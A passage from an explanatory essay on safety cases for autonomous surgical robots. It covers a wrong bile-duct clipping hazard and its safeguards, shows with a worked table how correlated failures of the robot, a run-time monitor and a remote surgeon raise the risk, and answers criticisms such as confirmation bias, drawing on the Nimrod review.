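If a surgeon has to place the ports, the hospital saves less of its surgeons' time. In the hospital with 20 robotic rooms and ten operations an hour, placing ports at ten minutes per patient would take 100 minutes of surgeons' time every hour. Two standby surgeons would spend five-sixths of their time on ports and would often be busy when an emergency call came. The hospital would need more surgeons, or assistants specially trained to place ports.

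Instrument exchange is closer to automation. SRT-H stopped for a person to supply each new clip or tool, and a humanoid like the one in RoboAssist might take over some of that work. That humanoid may fetch gauze early because it predicts that the surgeon will want it, but Jia and colleagues designed it so that a prediction alone can't trigger delivery. If the surgeon must finish disinfecting the skin first, the robot waits until it sees or hears evidence of that. The same rule would suit clips, because a record that somebody loaded the applier doesn't prove that the clip is still there. However, fitting a sterile instrument to a surgical robot is harder than handing over gauze.

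The last job is the swab count. Nurses count swabs, needles and instruments before the operation and again before the team closes the wounds. If the numbers differ, the team searches and may take an X-ray. Machines could help, since hospitals can already buy swabs with radio tags or printed codes. Identifying each swab is safer than counting, because if a pack holds one swab too many and one stays in the patient, the total still looks right.

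The risk of leaving a swab behind is probably greatest after a conversion, when the standby team packs the abdomen in a hurry. The swab count should therefore run on a computer separate from the robot's, because the robot may have just failed.

### A clip on the wrong duct

SACE describes a hazardous scenario by what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision it makes. For example, the robot is at the step of clipping the gallbladder's duct, the tube in front of it is the main bile duct, and the robot decides to close the clip. SACE leaves the robot's mistaken belief out of the description because the belief is a cause of the hazard, and there may be other causes.

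**Prevention.** The hospital excludes patients with inflammation. The robot clears Calot's triangle until exactly two tubes visibly run into the gallbladder. It then marks each clip for the remote surgeon to approve.

**Detection.** The best time to catch the mistake is after the duct is clipped but before it is cut, because a surgeon can often remove a clip, though it may have damaged the duct. The robot should therefore pause at that point for a check that doesn't depend on the ordinary camera picture. An X-ray with dye in the ducts shows where each one leads, but somebody usually has to make a small hole in a duct to inject the dye. Another dye avoids that hole because it is injected into a vein and passes into the bile, where it glows under near-infrared light, but thick fat can hide the glow.

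**Rescue.** If the robot hasn't cut yet, the standby surgeon can remove the clip and finish by hand. After a cut, a general surgeon would usually control any bleeding, leave a drain and send the patient to a specialist for the repair.

**Later discovery.** Recovery-room monitors would probably miss the injury, because a blocked or leaking bile duct seldom changes the pulse, blood pressure or oxygen level in the first few hours. Over the next few days, the patient may turn yellow or develop a fever and pain, often after going home. The hospital could phone every patient on the second and fifth days and arrange blood tests for anyone with symptoms. A second surgeon could also review the video on the evening of the operation.

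### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates gives the overall risk only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the robot marks the wrong duct in 1% of patients, a run-time monitor misses 10% of wrong marks, and the remote surgeon also misses 10%. Multiplying gives 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one wrong cut in 10,000 patients, which is a tenth of the rate the claim allows.

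This is correct only if the three failures are independent, and they probably aren't. The robot, the monitor and the surgeon all use the same camera, and the monitor may have been trained on the same videos as the robot. Suppose that in 1% of patients the main bile duct looks very similar to the gallbladder's own duct.

| | Ordinary anatomy (99% of patients) | Misleading anatomy (1%) | All patients |
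|---|---|---|---|
| Robot marks the wrong duct | 0.4% | 60% | 1% |
| Monitor would miss a wrong mark | 9.3% | 80% | 10% |
| Surgeon would miss a wrong mark | 9.6% | 50% | 10% |
| All three fail | 0.004% | 24% | 0.24% |

The averages are the same as before, but all three safeguards now fail in about 1 patient in 410. That is 24 times the first estimate and more than twice the limit in the claim. Nearly all the injuries happen to the few patients with misleading anatomy.

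The correct calculation uses conditional probabilities. Let *R* mean that the robot marks the wrong duct, *M* that the monitor misses the error and *S* that the surgeon misses it. The chance of all three is P(*R*) × P(*M* given *R*) × P(*S* given *R* and *M*). In this example, the second and third terms are 52% and 47%. Planting wrong marks in ordinary recordings would give a misleading figure of about 10% for each. The hospital needs to test the monitor and the surgeon on cases where the robot actually marked the wrong duct, and these are rare.

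In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues warn that identical components have the same weaknesses and fail on the same inputs. They recommend diversity, such as components built by different teams or to different specifications, but note that diversity is particularly hard to achieve in software.

Adding a different type of check can help much more than adding another of the same type. In this example, another camera-based check with the same miss rates as the monitor would lower the injury rate only from 0.24% to 0.19%. An X-ray check that missed 10% of errors, whatever the camera showed, would lower it from 0.24% to 0.024%.

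### Criticisms and replies

One criticism of safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. Another criticism is that they encourage paper compliance, in which completing the documents becomes the goal.

Both problems contributed to the failure of the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

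A safety case for a surgical robot would require a lot of documentation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety case for a car's automatic braking system, notes that AMLAS produces 34 pieces of safety evidence, and AMLAS covers only a learned component. A manufacturer could file all 34 for its clipping software, and the robot could still cut the wrong duct. Templates save work, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous.

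Independent review is the usual remedy for confirmation bias. SACE requires a design reviewer who is independent of the design work, and says that a high-risk system may need reviewers from another organisation. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, whom Haddon-Cave also criticised, so independence alone isn't enough. A hospital could ask its reviewers to find a patient for whom the safety argument fails, and could give them the recordings that fit the argument least well.

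Another remedy is to state the doubts in the safety case. SACE marks points in the argument where the writers must justify their confidence, and AMLAS calls for them to state assumptions and uncertainties. For the clipping branch, the first doubt would be that SRT-H has never dealt with a bleeding artery. A regulator who saw that beside the eight successes would be less likely to overrate those successes.

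The case also has to change as evidence comes in, but SACE covers only the work before a system enters use. *ACCESS* (2024) argues for moving some safety checks from development to run time, and builds an evolving case for an underwater vehicle. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) describes AC-ROS, software that uses a safety case to check automatically whether a robot is meeting its safety objectives. Its developers demonstrated it on a small four-wheeled research vehicle, a very different setting from surgery.

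A hospital could start by comparing the numbers in its safety case with its own records. Suppose the case assumes that the robot marks the wrong duct in 1% of patients, but remote surgeons veto six wrong marks in the first 200 operations. At a 1% rate, the hospital would expect two wrong marks, and would see six or more less than 2% of the time. It should stop and revise the case even if no patient has been harmed, because the surgeons may have missed other wrong marks.
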